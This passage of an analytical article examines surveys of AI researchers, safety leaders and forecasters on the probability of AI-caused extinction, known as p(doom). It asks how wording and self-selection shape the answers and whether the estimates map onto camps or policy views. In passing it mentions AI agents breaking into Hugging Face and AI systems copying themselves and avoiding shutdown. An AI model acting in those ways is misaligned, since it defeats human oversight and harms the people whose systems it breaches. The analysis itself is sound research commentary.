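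The three versions of the question together drew 1,489 answers, with a mean of 18.2 percent. Of these respondents, 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1, 10 and 25 percent, so about a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1 percent or less.

Although the median doubled, the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a fairly small share of respondents change their answers. Grace and colleagues had already found in 2023 that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Concern probably grew between the two rounds, but by much less than a factor of two.

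The December 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so the respondents hadn't seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, or the agents that broke into Hugging Face. AI Impacts also thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at the conferences it draws names from. The survey can't show whether these researchers are more worried than academics. If they are, the true median for the whole field is higher than the survey's.

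The researchers don't agree on a number, so it is wrong to quote 10 percent as an expert consensus. But half of them put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale at around 10 percent or higher. Hanania's conclusion from the spread, that "the field can't agree on anything", is therefore a little too strong. The estimates also contradict the claim that only outsiders and eccentrics worry.

People often simplify the 10 percent figure when they repeat it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI describes the median view as roughly a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and didn't specify that AI development would continue. Some respondents may therefore have given lower estimates because they expected governments to step in.

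*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. Their median estimate was 10.0 percent, and nine-tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than human experts give. According to the paper, these aren't independent judgments. The models have probably learned the results of published expert polls from their training data, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence.

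### Safety leaders and forecasters

People who work on existential risk give higher p(doom) estimates than AI researchers in general, and forecasters with no special interest in AI have given much lower ones. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that included both AI specialists and superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions.

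| Group | Date | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |
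| Safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The differences between groups are smaller than they look because the groups answered different questions. One tournament question covered only extinction. On another, about a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the specialists' median rose to 12 percent and the superforecasters' to about 2 percent. Counting disempowerment would presumably have raised the figures too.

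Even so, the superforecasters were far less worried than the specialists when both groups answered the same question. The specialists may have known something the superforecasters missed, or they may have entered the field because they were already worried, or both. The middle 90 percent of individual extinction forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37 percent, leaving out seven people who answered zero. The tournament took place before ChatGPT came out, so its figures are older than every dated figure in the table of named estimates.

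The institute now runs an ongoing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Most of its questions concern the pace of progress, which matters for any estimate of p(doom) by a given date. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of the forecasts. The experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10 percent. The median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

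In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, also reported by Portfolio, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, but only 17 percent of American adults did. The public evidently expects AI to be less capable and less beneficial than experts do, so its unease can't come mainly from a belief that superintelligence is close.

The safety leaders in the table attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small private meeting for people who work on reducing existential risks. The organisers surveyed them beforehand and published the answers of the 59 who agreed. The answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent. The most common answers were in the twenties, and nine people gave 70 percent or more.

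The question behind this group's 25 percent didn't mention AI, so the figure isn't strictly a p(doom). One respondent said that most of their probability came from the effects of technology in general, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. AI was surely the main worry for most of those present, but the AI-only figure would be somewhat lower.

Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently, so two people who expected the same future could have given very different answers. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought this might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's were around.

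The respondents' average would be expected to exceed that of other researchers, since someone who considers the risk tiny is unlikely to make a career of reducing it or attend a summit about it. It is more surprising that a quarter of them gave 14 percent or less. Critics also complained that the invitations favoured a particular social and intellectual circle, and one guessed that the invitees represented only about 30 percent of the thinking on the subject. The survey therefore doesn't cover even everyone who works on AI safety.

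### Smaller polls from late 2026

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest estimates, 60 to 80 percent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others considered the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. Still others thought nobody knew enough to give an estimate.

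People evidently still disagree when the definition is precise, but their disagreement is easier to interpret because the professors and their critics must be talking about the same event and deadline. Some people refused to answer, and a survey's median describes only those willing to give a number.

In early October the technology news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at at least 10 percent. This is close to the AI Impacts result, although the sample is small and "catastrophe" is vaguer than "extinction or similar disempowerment". Nearly 38 percent said malicious use by people would be the main danger over the next ten years.

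Another 10 percent estimate from the same autumn covers much milder outcomes. The AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked more than 270 experts about the next five years. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the experts estimated a 10 percent chance of AI causing over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, unless developers and governments introduce more safeguards. A large enough cyberattack could meet that definition without killing anyone.

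The article gives this figure just after Hinton's remark that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. It correctly introduces the figure with "Not all estimates are that alarming", but a reader who remembers only that both figures are 10 percent could easily miss the difference.

### How the wording changes the answers

The AI Impacts surveys randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question, so any large difference between the versions must come from the wording or from chance, rather than from the kind of person who answered.

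Question framing has its largest effect on dates. In the December 2024 survey, researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2042. They thought there was an even chance that AI would be able to automate every occupation by 2098. The dates are 56 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person can presumably do every job. AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large. Respondents may think of jobs like nursing or the priesthood when asked about occupations, and of benchmarks when asked about tasks.

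The extinction questions show a smaller effect. One version covers extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advances, and another covers only cases in which humans fail to control advanced AI. The narrower version can't be more likely, because the broader one includes every case it covers. Yet in 2023 the median estimate was 10 percent for the narrower version and 5 percent for the broader one. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made disaster easier to imagine.

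Similarly, the 100-year limit made no difference to the median in 2023, even though it excludes later catastrophes. Either most researchers think the danger will come within a century or not at all, or they paid little attention to the limit. The mean did fall slightly, from 16.2 to 14.4 percent.

AI Impacts finds it reassuring that its four questions about extinction-like outcomes all had medians of 5 or 10 percent in 2023. This does show that the result doesn't depend on one strangely worded question. But a change of wording can move the median as much as a year of AI progress did, since headlines reported an increase from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024.

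In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers object that asking about extinction at all makes it seem plausible. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions ask respondents to assume that someone will build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. One respondent, the University of Amsterdam's Tim van Erven, came to regret answering, because the questions didn't say how extinction would come about.

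Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies to the question about how good or bad the outcome would be if someone built such machines. It doesn't apply to the main extinction question, which asks about future AI advances and lets respondents assign a low probability if they doubt that such machines will exist. The two questions had the same median in 2023. Van Erven is right that the survey gives no mechanism, but adding one would probably have made the results worse, judging by the higher median for the question about humans losing control of AI.

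Respondents may also say "5 percent" when they mean "very unlikely". Few people have practice telling 5 percent from 0.05 percent, and the difference is enormous for a catastrophe of this size. This could make the median too high, and choosing respondents carefully can't fix it.

### Why only 3 percent named existential risk

A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London seems to contradict AI Impacts' findings. When asked an open-ended question about what worried them, only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio.

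The two results are compatible because they measure different things. People answer an open question with whatever is on their minds, but being asked for a probability makes them consider something they might not have thought about for months. For example, a homeowner might put the chance of a serious fire at 5 percent but still name damp as her biggest worry about the house.

AI Impacts' own data support this reading. In the December 2024 survey, 83 percent of researchers said the easier spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77 percent said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46 percent said so about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Largely the same researchers gave a median estimate of 10 percent for extinction or disempowerment.

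The open question measures how AI researchers rank their worries, while the probabilities measure whether they consider the risk of extinction negligible. So the 3 percent figure doesn't show that 97 percent of researchers dismiss the risk, and the 10 percent median doesn't show that researchers worry about it a lot.

AI Impacts also criticises how the London survey was done. The survey had a response rate of 4 percent, doesn't appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure bias in who replied, and apparently left out 20 percent of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts also calls the way the researchers chose whom to invite "not transparent". AI Impacts isn't a neutral judge of a rival survey, but a low response rate is a real weakness. Still, even if the true share were three times as high, existential risk would be the main concern of only a minority.

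### Who chooses to answer

The most serious doubt about any of these surveys is that worried people may be more eager to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 percent, and the median answer was in the 40–60 percent band. The question was adapted from AI Impacts' and asked more than two years later.

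The paper attributes much of the gap to self-selection, since people who attend a talk on AI risk tend to be interested in the subject. It also mentions that the audience weren't AI researchers, that they chose from bands instead of writing in a number, and that AI had advanced in the meantime. The organisers had also added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to imagine that nobody would try to stop the danger. Because all of these things differed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

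AI Impacts faces a milder version of the same problem. Most of the people it invited in 2023 never replied, so their views are unknown. Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face when Scientific American interviewed her, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracts junior people and those keen to have their views heard. She also points out that AI Impacts didn't invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences, who might well be more concerned with present harms.

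Critics also think the group's funding influenced how it framed the questions, because some of the money has come from organisations that promote effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy. Grace replies in the FAQ that funding for this sort of work has been easy to find, so the group has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. She also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI extinction.

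Her strongest evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent said the topic was a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. Enthusiasts therefore can't be responsible for the 2023 median.

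That is a convincing reply on self-selection, but it supports Dietterich's other criticism, that most respondents aren't "performing a careful risk analysis". If people who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, the figure may reflect a general impression, or a habit of saying "5 percent" for anything unlikely, more than expertise. Grace accepts part of this, writing that the forecasts are probably not reliable and are valuable because they disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

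People might also skip the survey because they find the subject silly. A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that around 10 percent of nonrespondents might have had reasons connected with their opinions, though she thinks the true share is lower. If the poll was right, these people would make up about 8.5 percent of everyone invited. If they would all have answered zero, and the other nonrespondents resembled the people who replied, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. In 2023 the answer at that percentile was still 5 percent.

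The weak part of that calculation is its assumption about the rest of the majority who did not respond, which AI Impacts has checked only for characteristics it could look up. Women were about a third less likely to respond than the average person invited, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment. These biases shift the results in different directions and are probably small. However, senior researchers who are too busy for surveys could still have different views from doctoral students who respond for the fee, and checking for sex and place of study would not detect that difference.

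## Do the estimates sort people into camps?

Newspapers often describe doomers and boosters as two teams. A camp in this sense is a group of people who share a set of beliefs and want the same policy. If p(doom) sorts people into camps, three things should be true:

1. The figures bunch into separate groups with a gap between them.
2. A person's figure predicts their other beliefs about AI.
3. A person's figure predicts the policy they want.

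The evidence so far suggests that the first claim is false and the second is partly true, and hardly anyone has tested the third properly. The second can be true without the first. Age predicts fairly well whether someone needs reading glasses, even though ages don't fall into two groups. Similarly, p(doom) could reveal a lot about a person's other views even if the estimates ran smoothly from 0 to 100%.

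### Is there a gap in the figures?

There is a gap among the best-known p(doom) estimates. Yann LeCun's is below 0.01 percent, and most of the others are 10 percent or more. But lists of well-known estimates over-represent people with extreme views, so they would probably show a gap whether or not the field as a whole had one.

AI Impacts' surveys of researchers show no such gap. The 1,321 people who answered its main extinction question in 2023 gave answers from 0 to 100 percent. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically fall from the average, was 23 percentage points.

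The December 2024 round supports the same conclusion. By Portfolio's figures, about a quarter of respondents chose an estimate from 10 up to 25 percent, and roughly another quarter chose one between 1 and 10 percent. Since about half of the respondents are between 1 and 25 percent, that range can't contain a wide gap between worried and unworried researchers.

There could still be a gap among the higher estimates. The mean was about 18 percent, which is possible only if the most worried quarter averaged between 37 and 62 percent. Some of them may have clustered at 50 percent, an answer people sometimes give when they have no idea. A cluster there wouldn't be much of a camp, since some of the people in it would be undecided.

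Averages and percentiles can't show whether the estimates form separate groups. The 2023 answers are public, so someone could check the full list, but they would have to allow for rounding. People say 5, 10 or 20 percent much more often than 7 or 13, which leaves small gaps in any chart of the answers. The result might also depend on the scale. An ordinary chart crowds 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent together at the left edge. People with very low figures might look like a separate group on a logarithmic scale, which spreads those figures out because each step multiplies the figure by ten.

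Some surveys produce two groups because they allow only two answers. Grace and colleagues mention two surveys that differ in this way. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36 percent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed. A 2023 poll gave 216 computer science professors more options. Only 20 percent were "extremely optimistic" about where AI would end up and 2 percent "extremely pessimistic", while two thirds chose "somewhat" optimistic or pessimistic. The first result looks like two camps and the second like one group leaning in one direction, although the surveys also asked different questions of different people.

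### The Roots of Disagreement study

The well-known study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) had two groups with a huge gap between their estimates, but only because the Forecasting Research Institute chose participants that way. It recruited 22 people, half concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned ones were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. For about two months in 2023, they debated each other's arguments and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds.

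The table gives each group's median forecasts.

| Group | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the debate | The same, after the debate | Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% | 30% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 40% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times as high as the sceptics' at the start, and still about 170 times as high after weeks of argument.

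The institute chose people with opposite views, which was a sensible way to study why they disagree, but it means the gap between their estimates doesn't show whether people in general fall into two groups. It is a mistake to quote 0.12 and 20 percent as the centres of two natural camps. The median for AI specialists in the institute's 2022 tournament was 3 percent, which is far from both.

The study is more useful on the second test, whether a person's figure predicts their other beliefs. The organisers considered several explanations for the disagreement, and found moderate evidence against the ideas that the groups had misunderstood each other or that they expected very different things from AI in the next few years. The groups differed more about the long run and about where the burden of proof lies. Sceptics tended to think that a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needs very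 strong evidence, while concerned participants tended to think that building something more capable than people is dangerous unless someone shows otherwise.

The search for cruxes had a similar result. One of the best short-term cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants estimated how much either answer would change their minds. After weighting these estimates by how likely each answer was, the organisers expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. People could therefore have similar expectations for the next few years, and even see the same test result, and still give figures more than a hundred times apart.

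Over a thousand years, however, the groups nearly agreed on the chance that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing (last column of the table). The sceptics put it at 30 percent, so they were not confident that AI would turn out well. They mostly doubted that a catastrophe would be existential and would come this century.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because people chosen for extreme answers to one question usually give less extreme answers to the next. But the concerned group's median went from well over a hundred times the sceptics' to only a third higher, which is probably too big a change for this effect alone to explain. Someone who sorted the same 22 people by their thousand-year forecasts might not have found two camps.

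The study can't separate the effect of people's estimates from the effect of their jobs. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, and human extinction has never happened. The specialists had spent years thinking about how AI might be different. So the difference in outlook may partly come from their professions, in which case the findings would apply less to sceptics and worriers elsewhere.

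### Field's "tool" and "agent" views

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveys AI experts more directly about the beliefs behind the disagreement and concludes that the experts cluster into two viewpoints. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses (about 10 percent). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field based the statements on objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

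Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. The "AI as uncontrollable agent" view combines two other statements: that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

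The table shows how many respondents agreed with these five statements and the average rating in each profession, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | View | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
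| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The 77 percent of experts (78 in the abstract) who think researchers should be concerned about a catastrophe don't necessarily expect one. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could easily think that concern is warranted.

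That figure also counts against the idea of two camps. If 43 percent of respondents agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 percent agree that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 percent must agree with both statements. The statements are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still be real, but one belongs to the tool view and the other to the agent view.

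The links between beliefs may also be weaker than the word "worldview" suggests. Field's diagram connects two statements if their correlation is at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other, though some of the links are stronger.

A bigger problem is that these correlations show which statements go together, not whether people form camps. They would look much the same if respondents were spread evenly between the two views. The averages don't help, because an average near 3 could come from two opposed camps or one undecided group. The standard deviations for the five statements in the table were between 1.0 and 1.3, which rules out an even split between strong agreement and strong disagreement, since that would give about 2. A milder split, between people who somewhat agree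 and people who somewhat disagree, would give about 1 and remains possible.

Despite the paper's title, the published results also don't include anybody's p(doom). They are correlations between agreement ratings, so they can't show that one camp has a low p(doom) and another a high one, though some later work has cited the survey as showing this. The claim may well be roughly right, since a person who thinks AI will resist being turned off presumably worries more than someone who thinks it's a tool. But someone who sees AI as an uncontrollable agent might still give a low figure because they expect governments to stop anyone from building it.

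The contrast between professions is sharper, but only a handful of safety researchers took part. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so the averages probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's research, so they are likely to have a lot in common.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In the survey, only 21 percent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. It means the tendency of AIs with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The survey also covered "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of those who knew that term, 15 percent agreed that we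 can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

This difference is real, but the causation could run the other way. People already worried about AI read about AI safety and learn the vocabulary, while people who think the subject is confused don't bother. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, those who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, which doesn't fit the idea that ignorance makes people sceptical.

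Field also tested whether a short reading would change respondents' views. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. The passages included one by Stuart Russell, a dramatic account of near-future AI by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news story that didn't mention existential risk. None of them made a clear difference. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews, and the result does resemble that of the 22 debaters. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Five minutes of reading would also be unlikely to overturn an expert's opinion, whether or not experts fall into camps.

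A few written answers don't fit either view. One respondent wrote that the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI, rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". This person takes catastrophe seriously but has no obvious place on a scale that runs from tool to agent.

### Optimists who take extinction seriously

The clearest evidence against two camps comes from a different question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Researchers had to assume that someone eventually builds machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These ranged from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

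Grace and colleagues found that 68 percent of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and 59 percent of the net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least the same chance. Almost two thirds of all respondents thought both extremes were possible.

Optimists who gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5 percent chance make up about 33 percent of everyone surveyed (0.68 × 0.48). Among all respondents, 58 percent gave such outcomes at least that chance. If "doomer" meant anyone in that 58 percent, more than half of the doomers would be optimists, who expect AI to turn out well.

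The figure says something about a person's general outlook, but at the levels most researchers choose, it is a poor guide to whether someone is hopeful. About 84 percent of the people who gave extremely bad outcomes less than 5 percent were net optimists, compared with about 56 percent of those who gave 5 percent or more. Part of that difference is automatic, because the five probabilities must add up to 100 percent and anything given to extremely bad outcomes can't go to good ones. For the same reason, anyone who gave extremely bad outcomes more than 50 percent couldn't be a net optimist, though someone who gave them less could still be a net pessimist.

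University College London's survey of AI researchers shows the same mixture. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent of them thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were about equal, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. They answered in the summer of 2024. A few months later, about half the respondents in AI Impacts' next survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more. The two surveys had different respondents, but if their views were similar, no more than about a fifth of the people who gave estimates of 10 percent or higher could have thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

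People who give substantial estimates also don't necessarily identify with other worried people. In 2023, 55 percent of researchers told AI Impacts that concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Since 58 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, at least about one in eight must have given both answers, apparently seeing some risk themselves but thinking that the public worries for bad reasons.

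A low p(doom) can mean that someone expects AI to be wonderful or that they expect it to be fairly ordinary. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) adds a middle ground to the usual pair of "techno-optimists", who expect an explosion of wealth, and "AI doomers", who expect a takeover. People in this middle ground, often economists, think both the hopes and the fears are hugely exaggerated. They would give a very low p(doom), as accelerationists would, but would disagree with accelerationists about almost everything else. Sorting by p(doom) would put these two groups together, even though accelerationists are closer to doomers in how powerful they expect AI to become.

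### Do the figures predict policy?

Field's survey has the most direct evidence on policy, though it relates policy to beliefs and not to p(doom). It asked when people should build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Agreement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI averaged 3.4 out of 5 among respondents who chose "soon" and 1.8 among those who chose "never". Field describes the link between preferred timing and the perceived seriousness of AI risk as one of the strongest in the data. Even so, there was little agreement on timing within any profession. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon" rather than "never".

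In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. The survey appears to be the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers from early October. According to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2 percent wanted development to slow down, 15.7 percent wanted a temporary pause, and 25.5 percent wanted to keep the current pace.

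Playtech's headline says almost 40 percent of researchers want a slowdown, and Sandle's summary says more than half want to slow or stop. Both are accurate, but "stop" makes a temporary pause sound permanent. The poll is also small, and a news site ran it online over nine days, so it can't establish what researchers across the field want.

The reports don't show whether people with higher estimates were more likely to want a slowdown. But the published percentages imply that about 56 people favoured a slowdown or a pause, while only 30 expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be negative. So at least 26 of the 56, or nearly half, wanted to slow down without expecting AI to be bad for humanity overall. Only 21 people named misaligned AI as the main danger of the next ten years, so at least 35 of the 56 either named another danger, such as criminals misusing AI or a few companies becoming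 too powerful, or didn't name one.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. About 65 people found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. That is nine more than wanted a slowdown or a pause, so at least nine people found the risk plausible but chose neither. Some of them may have thought that slowing down wouldn't work, or that a rival country would build such an AI first.

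AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Eighty percent chose "somewhat slower" (30 percent), the current speed (27 percent) or "somewhat faster" (23 percent). Only 5 percent chose "much slower" and 16 percent "much faster". If researchers belonged to two policy camps, many more of them should have chosen one of the extremes.

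In the same survey, 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 39 percent preferred faster progress. At least 9 percent must have wanted both, a combination that newspapers' guides to the two sides have no name for. Over 40 percent gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of at least 10 percent, but only 35 percent preferred slower progress. So some researchers who saw a considerable risk were content with the current speed or wanted AI to go faster. (These are estimates, because AI Impacts put different questions to different random groups.)

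The loose connection is unsurprising, because the policy someone favors depends on how much risk they will accept as well as how much they think there is. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked about both in a 2026 survey of people with national security experience. According to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 47 percent had worked in the US Defense Department and nearly a quarter had spent at least 20 years in government. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 percent put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain American leadership in AI. Most of them apparently thought the risk had already reached the most they would accept to stay ahead.

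Asking how much risk a person would accept is more useful for predicting their policy views than asking for their p(doom). A person who estimates a 5 percent risk but would accept only 1 percent has a reason to call for a slowdown, while a person who estimates 20 percent and would accept 30 does not. If people's thresholds vary as much as their estimates do, the estimate alone won't be much help. The result applies to officials and policy specialists, though, and AI researchers may set their thresholds differently.

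Growiec and Prettner show how much can depend on the threshold. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity whether to accept some risk of extinction in exchange for enormous economic growth. In their main model, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk, and might refuse to develop the technology if nobody could eliminate the risk. Extra wealth matters less and less as people get richer, so no amount of growth fully makes up for the chance of losing everything.

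That result changes if the benefits of wealth have no upper limit. The planner may then go ahead at the same probability of extinction, because the gains from AI can outweigh the risk, but it would still spend a lot to make the technology safer. So two people with the same p(doom) could disagree about building superintelligence because only one of them thinks a thousand times more wealth would make life far better. Both would want more spending on safety, which may be why 70 percent of researchers could support more safety research while disagreeing so widely about the risk.

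## Is someone at twenty percent a doomer?

Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent, and the news agency AFP lists him among the doomers. Yet by his own figure there will probably be no catastrophe. Someone who wanted to defend AFP's choice could argue as follows:

1. Journalists and critics already use "doomer" for people whose estimates lie between 10 and 25 percent.
2. A one-in-five chance of human extinction would justify drastic measures to prevent it.
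3. People at 20 percent therefore take the same practical stance as people at 90 percent, and "doomer" is a name for that stance.

The argument against calling someone at 20 percent a doomer is that foretelling doom means expecting it, and this person expects humanity to avoid it. A threshold that low would also make a large share of AI researchers doomers.

### Whom people call a doomer at 10 to 25 percent

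Some people in this range are called doomers. AFP's list also includes Geoffrey Hinton, whose usual public figure is 10 to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, who has said 25 percent. But AFP's guide doesn't give anyone's p(doom), so AFP probably chose these people for their public warnings rather than their estimates.

Many people with similar estimates are not called doomers. Lina Khan, at about 15 percent, calls herself an optimist. The podcaster Lex Fridman has given about 10 percent, and few people would call him a doomer. Vitalik Buterin, at 12 percent, appeared on Doom Debates in August 2025 in an episode titled "Vitalik vs. AI Doomer", where "Doomer" referred to the host, Liron Shapira. The Los Angeles Times uses the word, but it quoted Evan Hubinger's remark that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" without calling him a doomer.

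Some people at 20 percent are called doomers, but their estimate isn't the reason. Opponents' use of a word is also weak evidence of what it means. For example, opponents of a tax sometimes call its supporters communists when they aren't.

### What a one-in-five chance would justify

If the 20 percent refers to extinction, then with about eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 1.6 billion deaths, roughly twenty times that of the Second World War.

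Risk managers demand action over much smaller dangers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many frameworks for governing risk treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable", and such a risk would normally make precautions mandatory. The article is about the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which counts some events far less severe than extinction as catastrophes.

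The experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10 percent likely to cause such a catastrophe by 2030. They still put five above 10 percent assuming that companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. The experts were recruited for their knowledge of the harms of AI, so they may well be more worried than AI researchers in general.

The comparison supports the claim that 20 percent is too high to ignore, but the two figures cover different lengths of time. A 20 percent chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 1.5 percent in any five-year period. That is well below the 10 percent line, though extinction is far worse than the outcomes the line was meant for.

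A high risk also isn't enough to justify a drastic measure, which has to reduce the risk by enough to outweigh the harm it does. Suppose a ban on superintelligence would cut the chance of extinction from 20 percent to 15. That would save 400 million lives on average. About 60 million people die every year, and someone might believe that superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths. Each year of delay would then lead to 30 million deaths, and a ban lasting more than about 13 years would do more harm than good.

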